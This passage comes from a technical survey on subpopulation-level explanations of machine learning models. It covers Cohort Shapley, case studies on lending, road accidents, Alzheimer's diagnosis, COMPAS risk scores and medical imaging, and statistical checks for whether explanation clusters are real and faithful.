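| none | all ten applicants | 50 | 0 |
| income | five with a high income | 80 | 30 |
| neighbourhood | five from North | 68 | 18 |
| both | four from North with a high income | 80 | 30 |

Revealing the neighbourhood adds 18 points if it comes first and nothing if it comes after income, so its Cohort Shapley value is (18 + 0)/2 = 9. Income's value is (30 + 12)/2 = 21. As in the earlier hiring example, a marginal method would give income all 30 points because it is the only feature the model uses.

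In this example, all five applicants from North get 9 points for their neighbourhood and all five from South get −9, although the model ignores it. This is deliberate, because Mase and colleagues want to detect practices such as redlining, in which a lender disadvantages certain neighbourhoods, even if the model never receives the neighbourhood as an input. They caution that a large value isn't proof of redlining and should be investigated further.

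Mase and colleagues also found this difference in real data. They fitted XGBoost to Boston house prices and explained the prediction for one census tract. The model hardly used the share of land zoned for large lots, and a marginal method gave this feature a score of zero. Cohort Shapley ranked it among the top three, because tracts with large lots also differ in their residents' social status, which the model does use. The crime rate ranked first with the marginal method but near the bottom with Cohort Shapley. Mase and colleagues attribute its high marginal score to an artificial tract unlike any in the data, where the model's prediction was probably unreliable.

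One weakness of cohort Shapley is that cohorts shrink as S grows, so the smallest may contain only the person in question. The results also depend on how close two values must be to count as similar. As with SHAP, signed values average to zero over the whole population, so Mase and colleagues rank features globally by applying the Shapley formula to the square of v(S).

### Reliance, association and cause

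"Neighbourhood matters for these applicants" can mean three different things, and each requires its own evidence.

| Claim about a group | Evidence for it |
|---|---|
| The model relies on the feature | Predictions change when the feature changes and the others stay fixed |
| The feature predicts the outcome | Actual outcomes differ between members with different values |
| The feature causes the outcome | Outcomes change when someone intervenes on the feature, as in an experiment |

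In the lending example, the model doesn't rely on the neighbourhood. The neighbourhood may still predict who repays, since it is correlated with income. Neither the model nor its explanations can show whether moving house would change anyone's ability to repay.

Cohort Shapley measures whether a feature helps to predict the model's predictions, so it doesn't directly establish any of the three claims. Mase and colleagues note that an analyst can replace the predictions with the actual outcomes, which makes it a measure of the second claim. Running both versions in each group would show where the model's predictions follow a pattern that the outcomes don't.

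### Road accidents

*FLEX*, the November 2025 study of accident severity, shows how easily a comparison of groups can turn into a causal claim. Each feature's score is how often it changes in counterfactuals, which are severe accidents altered so that a random forest classifies them as minor. The scores for the whole dataset came from 200 severe accidents. Driving experience ranked first, changing in 34% of the counterfactuals.

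The correlations of 0.35 for experienced drivers and 0.50 for inexperienced ones are based on far less data. Each group consisted of one randomly chosen accident and the four most similar ones. All five accidents in the experienced group were collisions between vehicles at crossings, on asphalt and in normal weather, so they represent one type of accident better than experienced drivers as a group. With only nine features, a rough 95% interval for the correlation of 0.50 runs from −0.25 to 0.87, so the true rankings for inexperienced drivers and for everyone could be almost the same or unrelated.

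Among the experienced drivers, 42% of the counterfactuals reduced the driver's experience, so less experience went with a lower predicted severity. *FLEX* suggests overconfidence as a possible reason and proposes retesting drivers some years after they get their licence, though it calls for experts to examine the finding first. The counterfactuals support only the claim that the model relies on experience in these five cases. The dataset also includes only journeys with accidents. Experienced drivers may avoid many minor collisions, which would make the accidents they do have more severe on average even if experience never made an accident worse.

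### Alzheimer's disease in two cohorts

In *Multimodal Cross-Attention Deep Learning for Explainable Alzheimer's Disease Diagnosis*, Brima, Atemkeng and colleagues (2026) compared groups of patients from two research projects. They trained networks on records from ADNI, which recruited people at every stage from healthy to Alzheimer's disease, then applied the networks without retraining to 1,703 records from OASIS-3. In OASIS-3, 78% of the records came from cognitively normal people, compared with 35% in ADNI.

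The score on the Mini-Mental State Examination, a short test of memory and thinking, was the most important of the seven clinical features in both cohorts. The order of the other features within each diagnosis differed between the cohorts, even though the network applied the same rule to OASIS-3 as to the other cohort. As in the hospital example, one rule can produce different rankings for different patients. Interactions could also have contributed.

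Within each cohort, SHAP and integrated gradients ranked the features almost identically, with correlations of 0.94 in ADNI and 0.96 in OASIS-3. These correlations don't measure how similar the cohorts are.

Even when the same feature ranks first in every dataset, it may not predict equally well in all of them. Brima and colleagues trained one network on the clinical features alone to separate healthy people from those with mild impairment. Its AUC was 0.90 in ADNI but only 0.56 in OASIS-3, barely better than chance. Doctors also use cognitive tests to make the diagnosis that the network predicts, so the cognitive score's top rank is partly circular and is weak evidence about what causes the disease.

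### Defendants whose risk depends on race

In the next case, a feature's average effect was small because it combined larger and smaller effects. Using data on 3,373 African-American and Caucasian defendants, Herbinger and colleagues trained a support vector machine to predict whether a defendant's COMPAS score for risk of violent reoffending was high or low. The model used five features: age, number of prior crimes, severity of the charge, ethnicity and gender.

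Partial dependence showed only a slightly higher predicted risk for African-American than for Caucasian defendants, and for women than for men. GADGET then split the defendants into four groups by age, at about 32, and by number of prior crimes, which removed 86% of the heterogeneity in the features' effects.

Ethnicity and gender had larger effects in two regions, younger defendants with few prior crimes and older defendants with many, than in the other two, where their effects were small. An auditor who saw only the overall averages could conclude that ethnicity hardly mattered and miss that it mattered more for some defendants. Herbinger and colleagues consider this a possible sign of learned bias. Their published intervals show how much the effects vary among defendants within a region, not whether another sample of defendants would give the same result.

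These differences are evidence only of what the support vector machine relies on, and Herbinger and colleagues stress that they can't draw conclusions about COMPAS itself. Ethnicity may stand in for information that COMPAS uses but the five features lack. The analysis also can't establish whether ethnicity predicts reoffending, because the model learned to predict COMPAS ratings, not whether people reoffended.

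### Explanations that are less faithful for some people

Comparing explanations between groups is misleading if they are more faithful for one group than for another. After finding the gaps in surrogates' fidelity described earlier, Balagopalan and colleagues looked for causes. For the intensive-care data, they trained new models using ten features that carried little information about the patient's sex. The surrogates' fidelity then differed from the average by at most 0.6 points for either sex. But when they measured fidelity by AUC instead of accuracy, decision-tree surrogates still had gaps of up to 6.6 points.

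*Fairness via Explanation Quality* (Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2022) compared groups on the fidelity of their explanations, whether similar people get similar explanations, and how many features an explanation uses. Differences between groups were more common for neural networks than for linear models. To test fidelity for networks, the researchers made small random changes to every feature outside an explanation's top few and measured how much the prediction moved. If predictions are more sensitive to small changes in one group, that group will score worse even when its explanations name the right features.

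The same difficulty affects *Gender Bias in Explainability* (Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues, 2025), a larger study that tested six attribution methods on five language models, mostly using pairs of sentences that differed only in gendered words. It measured how faithful, simple and stable the explanations were. Of 5,040 combinations of settings, 72.4% showed a statistically significant difference between male and female sentences; chance alone would produce about 5%. In 54.8% of all combinations, the averages also differed by at least a fifth of a standard deviation.

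The differences persisted when Dhaini and colleagues trained two of the models from scratch on perfectly balanced data, and they conclude that the explanation methods contribute to them. But a model trained on balanced data can still treat the genders differently. The task here was to identify the gender in a sentence, so the two groups were also the two classes, and a network could learn to detect female words and predict "male" whenever it finds none. Removing "she" would then change its prediction but removing "he" would not, and a standard test of faithfulness would score the two groups differently even if the attributions were exact. Differences were less frequent when gender had a weaker influence on the task. For each model, the explanation methods also often worked better for the same gender, which suggests that the model largely determines the direction of the gap.

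Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation*, examined such causes with simulated data, where they could change one condition at a time. The gap in explanation quality grew when

- the training data lacked part of the range of one group's feature values
- the relationship between a feature and the outcome differed between groups
- the model lacked a feature that affects the outcome.

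These effects were stronger for neural networks than for linear models. Improving only the explanation method may therefore not remove the cause of the gap.

### Breast density and the mix of cases

Jaheen's study of mammograms shows how much of a gap can come from the cases themselves. Dense breast tissue can hide cancers, so doctors would most need reliable heatmaps for patients with it. Three networks learned to tell malignant from benign lesions, and Jaheen checked whether the brightest point of each heatmap fell on or within 5 millimetres of the cancer. With Grad-CAM, it did for 44% of cancers in dense breasts and 58% in other breasts. A randomly placed point would have hit slightly more often in dense breasts than in others, so chance doesn't explain the gap.

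However, 59% of the cancers in dense breasts were clusters of tiny calcium deposits, compared with 32% in other breasts, and the heatmaps were worse at locating these clusters than solid lumps. A regression that adjusted for lesion type, lesion size and several other factors reduced the gap from 14.1 to 7.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.0 to 12.4). The remaining gap was no longer significant after correction for the number of tests in the study.

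Adjusting for lesion type can also remove too much of the gap. If dense tissue hides lumps more than it hides calcium deposits, density affects which cancers radiologists find and so causes part of the difference in lesion type. Jaheen therefore recommends reporting the gap before and after adjustment.

A heatmap that misses the cancer may still be faithful to the network. When Jaheen replaced the lesion with surrounding tissue, the networks' scores fell less for dense breasts, so the networks relied less on the lesion in those images. Some of the heatmaps that highlighted other areas may have accurately shown that the network was using the wrong evidence.

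### When accuracy differs but the heatmaps look alike

Groups can also differ in accuracy even when their explanations look similar. In *Beyond Predictive Fairness*, Djoumessi and Berens (2026) trained a network to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. It found 77% of cases among patients of Indian origin but only 54% among Caucasian patients. The researchers averaged the explanation heatmaps within each of five ethnic groups and compared the averages using a score that is 1 when two averages are identical. Each group's average similarity to the others was between 0.89 and 0.92.

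The difference in detection may partly reflect how advanced the disease was. The mildest grade made up 31% of cases among patients of Indian origin, 46% among Caucasian patients and 49% among Asian patients. But the network found 68% of the cases among Asian patients, so severity can't be the whole explanation.

The similar heatmaps don't establish that the network used the same evidence in every group. The similarity between individual heatmaps and their own group's average was only 0.53 to 0.57, so the averages leave out most of what varies from patient to patient. Djoumessi and Berens also included only photographs that the network had classified correctly, so the comparison left out the missed cases that make up the gap in detection.

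## Checking that the groups are real and the explanations faithful

A clustering algorithm divides almost any set of attributions into groups, and an attribution method produces scores for any prediction. Neither result shows by itself that the network treats the groups differently or relies on the features with high scores. Several tests can help, but a method can pass any one of them and still give misleading results.

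### Repeating the analysis

The groups can change from run to run because training usually starts from random weights, methods such as LIME alter inputs at random, and K-medoids starts from random medoids. Varying one of these at a time shows which of them changes the groups. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026), for example, repeats the SHAP calculation with five random sets of 100 reference inputs to separate the variation due to SHAP from the variation due to the model.

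Cluster labels are arbitrary, so cluster 1 in one run may be cluster 2 in the next. The adjusted Rand index doesn't depend on the labels, because it measures how often two groupings agree on whether each pair of inputs belongs together. After a correction for chance, identical groupings score 1 and unrelated ones score about 0.

*Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (Bensmail, 2026) separates the model's effect on an explanation from the effect of the patients being explained. Bensmail rebuilt a published method that predicts from gene activity whether a tumour will resist radiation, trained it on 20 random samples of the patients, and used SHAP to list each model's top 50 genes. The table compares lists based on 40 patients each.

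| What differs between the two lists | Overlap (shared genes ÷ all genes listed) | Approximate number of shared genes |
|---|---|---|
| Patients only | 0.887 | 47 of 50 |
| Model only | 0.108 | 10 of 50 |
| Both | 0.099 | 9 of 50 |

Resampling only the patients would have made these explanations look very stable. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) found a milder version of the problem in 50 models trained on the same data with different random seeds. The order of importance was unstable for 23% of feature pairs, and for 37% when the test data also varied.

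Groups that disappear after the network is retrained are poor evidence for conclusions about the disease, but their disappearance doesn't matter if a hospital only wants to understand the one network it uses.

Retraining a deep network can also reverse the signs of its attributions without changing any prediction. Suppose a network gives class 1 a score of x and class 0 a score of −x. Subtracting 2x from both scores gives −x and −3x. The difference is still 2x, so the predicted probabilities are the same, but raising x now lowers the score for class 1. Bensmail trained 100 networks on each of 100 data splits, and in 95 of the splits at least one pair of networks had opposing SHAP attributions. Explaining the difference between the two class scores avoids this ambiguity.

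### Changing the attribution method or baseline

GAM's appendix shows how much the baseline can matter. In the synthetic test with two equal groups, GAM produced clusters close to the intended 1,000 inputs each when it used LIME, but clusters of 610 and 1,390 when it used integrated gradients. The smaller cluster's medoid gave 89% of its weight to feature A, and the larger cluster's gave 99% to feature B, so at least 390 of the inputs for which only A predicts the class must be in the B cluster. Even if there were no other errors, the adjusted Rand index between these clusters and the true groups would be only 0.37, compared with 0.91 for LIME.

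The choice of baseline greatly affected the cluster sizes for integrated gradients, and both the cluster sizes and the feature scores for DeepLIFT. LIME has no baseline input, and its attributions varied only slightly with the width of the neighbourhood it samples.

Ibrahim and colleagues searched for a baseline that gave a neutral prediction, but many inputs can meet that condition. For example, the function f = A + B − 3 predicts 2 for an input with A = 3 and B = 2, and 0 for all three baselines in the table.

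| Baseline (A, B) | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 0 | 2 |
| (2, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 2) | 2 | 0 |

Each row correctly compares the input with a different baseline, yet GAM could put that input in the A cluster or the B cluster depending on the baseline. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* therefore treats this dependence as a fault only if researchers leave the baseline unstated or present the result as the only correct one.

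An analyst should recompute the groups with several defensible baselines and at least one other attribution method. If the groups change, the survey recommends first checking that the methods explain the same output, use the same features and make the same comparison. The next step is to rerun each method with more samples to measure its approximation error. Agreement is reassuring, but it doesn't prove the groups are real because two methods can share a flaw.

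### Why a silhouette score can't certify a group

The silhouette score can be high even if there are no separate groups. Suppose the share of attribution given to feature A is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across 1,000 inputs. Clustering with K = 2 splits this range at 0.5. An input at 0.1 has an average distance of 0.17 to the inputs in its own half and 0.65 to those in the other half, so its silhouette score is (0.65 − 0.17)/0.65 = 0.74. The average score over all inputs is 0.63.

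A significance test between the clusters would be even more misleading. The two halves average 0.25 and 0.75, about 55 standard errors apart, but this difference is not evidence that the groups exist, because the algorithm split the data to make the halves differ on this score.

Bensmail found the same problem in a study of 10,000 logistic regressions that distinguish tumours from normal tissue. The models differed in how strongly training penalised large weights, and their explanations changed gradually with this setting. For SHAP values, the average silhouette was 0.665 with three clusters, 0.662 with four and 0.651 with five. Such similar scores suggest that the clustering algorithm is dividing a continuum. With LIME, two clusters scored best in every data split, although those explanations also changed gradually.

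Clustering can return the wrong number of groups even when the true answer is known. Bensmail created data with two interchangeable copies of one useful feature, trained 50 models, and clustered their explanations. The procedure returned five clusters, in which the first copy received 98%, 74%, 49%, 32% and 5% of the credit. The models had split the credit in many different proportions, and the clustering divided this range into five groups.

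### Comparing with a null

A null test runs the same procedure on data or models that lack the structure being tested for. Bensmail shuffled the labels "tumour" and "normal" among the samples and retrained the models, which were then less accurate than always predicting the more common class. The procedure still returned an average of two clusters across 20 data splits.

Similarity between explanations did distinguish the real models from the null. Bensmail measured it by cosine, which is 1 when two attributions point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. With the real labels, every pair of explanations had a cosine above 0.5, while in two versions of the null only 51% and 67% of pairs did. This shows that models trained on real labels agree more with each other than the null models do, but it doesn't show that they form two groups.

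Bensmail clustered the explanations of many fitted models, not of inputs. Each point was one model's average attribution over a set of patients, so the study doesn't show how often GAM or SpRAy would find false groups of inputs. But for these methods too, a cluster count means little until the analyst knows how many clusters the same procedure returns on data without real groups.

Shuffled labels are a less suitable null for groups of inputs. A large network can memorise shuffled labels and may then treat different inputs in genuinely different ways. Three other nulls answer more specific questions:

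- **Are the scores related to each other?** Shuffle each feature's scores among the inputs separately, then cluster again. This preserves the spread of each feature's scores but breaks the links between features.
- **Does the network apply different rules?** Fit a model that adds up one curve per feature to the network's predictions, then cluster that model's attributions for the same inputs. If it produces equally distinct groups, they may reflect where the inputs lie and not any interaction.
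- **Do the groups depend on what the network learned?** Replace the network's weights with random ones and recompute the attributions. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists guided backpropagation and deconvolution, two older heatmap methods, as failing this check. Groups that survive it come largely from the inputs or the attribution method.

For a null that involves shuffling, the analyst repeats the procedure many times and calculates

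p = (1 + number of null runs that score at least as high) / (1 + number of null runs).

If 30 of 200 null runs match or beat the real silhouette score, p = 31/201 = 0.15, which is weak evidence for groups. A small p is evidence against only the null the analyst tested. *Causal Clustering for Conditional Average Treatment Effects Estimation and Subgroup Discovery* (2025), which looks for groups that respond differently to a treatment, also includes a test on artificial data with no true clusters.

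### Planting groups with a known answer

The opposite test uses data that does contain groups. For deep networks, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes a procedure that inserts a known shortcut into the training data, verifies that the trained network uses it, and checks whether the explanation ranks it near the top. Verification matters because the network may ignore the shortcut. When the method being tested is meant to find subpopulations, the shortcut should appear in only some of the inputs, like the coloured digits used to test SpRAy.

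The test should score the groups as well as the features. Amoukou and Brunel used the function that switches between two linear formulas to measure how much of the total score went to unimportant features. The average was 12% for Shapley values, 2% for R-LOCO, and 3% for a version of R-LOCO that received the correct groups. This measure therefore can't distinguish correct groups from slightly wrong ones, but the adjusted Rand index can.

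### Placing new inputs

Groups should also describe inputs that had no part in forming them. A useful procedure is to

1. Form the groups and their explanations on half the data.
2. Train a small decision tree to predict each input's group from its feature values.
3. Use the tree to place the other inputs, without looking at their attributions.
4. Compute their attributions and compare them with the explanation of the assigned group.

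Assigning new inputs to groups by their attributions would make the last step circular, because each input would join the group whose attributions it already resembled. Methods that split the inputs by rules can skip the second step. For image data, an image classifier can replace the tree.

If the new inputs match their groups' explanations no better than randomly assigned inputs would, the groups have no usable description in terms of the features. The groups may still be real, because a small tree may be too simple to describe them. A successful test doesn't prove the groups are separate either. In the example with evenly spread scores, a rule that predicts those scores would place most new inputs on the correct side of 0.5, even though the boundary is arbitrary.

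### Measuring variation within groups

Amoukou and Brunel recommend checking the variance of the scores within each cluster, but this variance usually falls as the number of clusters grows. Cutting evenly spread scores into four equal pieces reduces it to a sixteenth of its original value, and putting each input in its own cluster reduces it to zero. Comparisons are therefore fair only between methods that use the same number of clusters. Averaging the variance across clusters can also hide one that is badly described, so the analyst should report each cluster's variance.

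More clusters also mean fewer inputs in each. Amoukou and Brunel found that using more clusters than true regions did little harm to feature rankings, as long as each cluster had enough inputs.

### Why small groups give noisy scores

The uncertainty of an average score depends on its standard error,

SE = s / √n,

where s is the standard deviation of the scores and n is the number of inputs. Suppose feature A has an average score of 0.40 and feature B has 0.30, both with a standard deviation of 0.30.

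| | 1,000 inputs | 20 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error of A's average | 0.0095 | 0.067 |
| 95% interval for A's average | 0.38 to 0.42 | 0.26 to 0.54 |
| Standard error of the difference, if the scores are uncorrelated | 0.013 | 0.095 |
| Difference of 0.10, in standard errors | 7.5 | 1.05 |

A clearly ranks above B in the large group, but the same difference could easily arise by chance in the small group. A single unusual input also changes the small group's average more. Raising its score for A by 1 point raises the average by 0.05 in a group of 20 but by only 0.001 in a group of 1,000.

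The formula applies to averages but not to GAM's medoids. The analyst can resample the inputs and repeat the clustering to see how much a medoid varies. Neither the formula nor resampling accounts for differences between trained models, which in Bensmail's study were far larger than differences between patients.

### Masking the named features

The tests so far mostly concern the groups. To check the explanations, the analyst changes the features that an explanation ranks highly and measures how the prediction responds. Oliva and Lago-Fernández (2026), in *A Human-Centered Validation of the Explainability-Performance Coefficient*, combine two such measurements. They remove the k% of features with the lowest scores, then separately remove all the others, and calculate

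EPC = (k/100) × (performance without the low-scoring features − performance without the high-scoring features) / original performance.

Suppose a network is 90% accurate with all its features, 85% accurate without the lowest-scoring 80% of them, and 35% accurate without the highest-scoring 20%. The result is 0.8 × (0.85 − 0.35)/0.90 = 0.44. A random ranking would usually score below zero here, because removing a random 80% of the features normally lowers accuracy more than removing a random 20%.

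To check whether the groups add information, the analyst can run the test within each group using that group's own ranking, the other groups' rankings and the whole dataset's ranking. The table shows the average squared change in the prediction for the two-formula function, which equals x₁ + x₂ when x₆ ≤ 0 and x₃ + x₄ otherwise. Masking replaces a feature with its average, which is 0.

| Features masked | Inputs with x₆ ≤ 0 | Inputs with x₆ > 0 |
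|---|---|---|
| x₁ and x₂ | 0.67 | 0 |
| x₃ and x₄ | 0 | 0.67 |
| x₆ | 0 | 1.33 |

Each group's top features matter in that group and have no effect in the other, which is good evidence that the groups need separate explanations. If swapping the rankings made no difference, one ranking would be enough for both groups. R-LOCO did well in masking tests on real data, but those tests compared methods and did not swap rankings between groups.

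The last row can mislead. Setting x₆ to 0 selects the first formula, so it changes predictions only for inputs that used the second one, even though x₆ decides the formula for every input. Drawing the replacement values from the whole dataset would give 0.67 in both groups, and drawing them from the input's own group would give 0 in both. The report therefore needs to include the replacement values.

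### When a masked input is unlike the training data

Masking can create inputs unlike any in the training data. For example, replacing a child's height with the adult average while leaving the weight unchanged produces a very unusual combination, and covering part of a photograph with a grey square produces an unnatural image. The prediction may then change because the input is strange, not because the hidden feature mattered.

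One remedy, ROAR (remove and retrain), removes the top features from the training data, trains a new network, and compares its accuracy with that of a network trained after random removals. The new network is used to missing features, but it is not the network that the explanation describes. If the data contain a near-copy of a removed feature, the new network can use the copy instead. ROAR also requires a full training run for every level of removal.

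According to *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026), later researchers found that the shape of a mask can also reveal the class. For example, if an explanation always outlines the animal, a network can recognise a giraffe from the shape of the hole. These researchers therefore filled the holes with plausible content instead of retraining. The same paper uses random deletions of equal size as a control, which is a sensible minimum for other masking tests.

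*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines faithfulness by two conditions. The scores must predict the effects of changes to the input within a set tolerance, and the network must have been trained on inputs with such changes. Most existing networks don't meet the second condition for masking because they weren't trained on masked inputs.

Even when masking produces the expected output, the network may have reached it in a different way. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) examines whether the network, given a partly masked image, still uses the internal features that supported its prediction for the original image. This check is particularly relevant to groups based on internal concepts.

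Realistic edits cause fewer of these problems. Removing the source tag from a horse photograph left an ordinary picture of a horse, so the change in the prediction was easier to interpret. One successful edit doesn't show that the feature matters throughout the group, so an analyst should make such edits to many members of the group and to inputs outside it.

### Testing whether people reach correct conclusions

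Groups that look meaningful can still lead people to the wrong conclusions. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested two algorithms, Domino and PlaneSpot, that search for groups of images on which a network makes many errors. They showed 15 computer science students 20 images from each group and asked them to describe the kind of image the network did badly on, such as "broccoli on pizza". They then collected more images that fitted each description and measured the network's accuracy on them.

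Of the 180 descriptions, 136 had at least 15 matching images. The researchers counted a description as correct if accuracy on its matching images was more than 20 percentage points below average.

| Source of the images | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|
| Domino | 73% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% |
| Random errors | 35% |

Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant. Some verdicts may also be wrong, because an accuracy near 70% measured on 15 images has a standard error of about 12 percentage points.

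For the two algorithms, 60% of the descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 images were correct, compared with 61% of all descriptions. Johnson and colleagues suggest that the algorithms select the failures from a larger group, and that the network may do well on most of that group. All three people who saw the same images gave equivalent descriptions for only a quarter of the groups.

These groups were based on errors, not attributions, but the same risk applies to clusters of heatmaps. Even if every picture in a cluster shows a hurdle, the network may not use hurdles in every picture that contains one, so someone has to test the description on new pictures.

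People may also overlook a shortcut unless they know what to look for. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) compared practitioners who had been told about possible shortcuts with others who had not. It concludes that explanations can reveal reliance on a visible shortcut if the user knows about it in advance, but not reliably otherwise. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a way to score explanation methods on unknown shortcuts and argues that some may be effective. Both kinds of test are useful because an explanation can contain evidence of a shortcut that people fail to notice.

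Asking people which explanation they prefer is a poor substitute for checking that it is faithful, because the result depends on who takes part. In *Evaluation of Human-Understandability of Global Model Explanations using Decision Tree* (2023), 11 participants strongly preferred local explanations, 16 strongly preferred global ones, and the other 22 had weaker preferences.

A better study would give some participants the explanations for each group and others a single ranking for the whole dataset. All participants would predict how the network responds to changes in new inputs, and the researchers would compare these predictions with the network's actual responses. GAM's user studies did not include this comparison.

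### A checklist for reporting

A report on subpopulation explanations should include

- the network output that the method explains, the attribution method, and the baseline or reference distribution
- the distance measure, the number of groups, and how the analyst chose that number
- the size of each group, the variation within it, and the uncertainty of its main scores
- how much the groups change with new random seeds, data samples, baselines and trained networks
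- what the same procedure returns on a stated null
- how well the explanations fit new inputs placed without using their attributions
- the effect of changing the named features inside and outside each group, with the replacement values and a random control
- who described the groups in words, and whether anyone tested those descriptions on new inputs.
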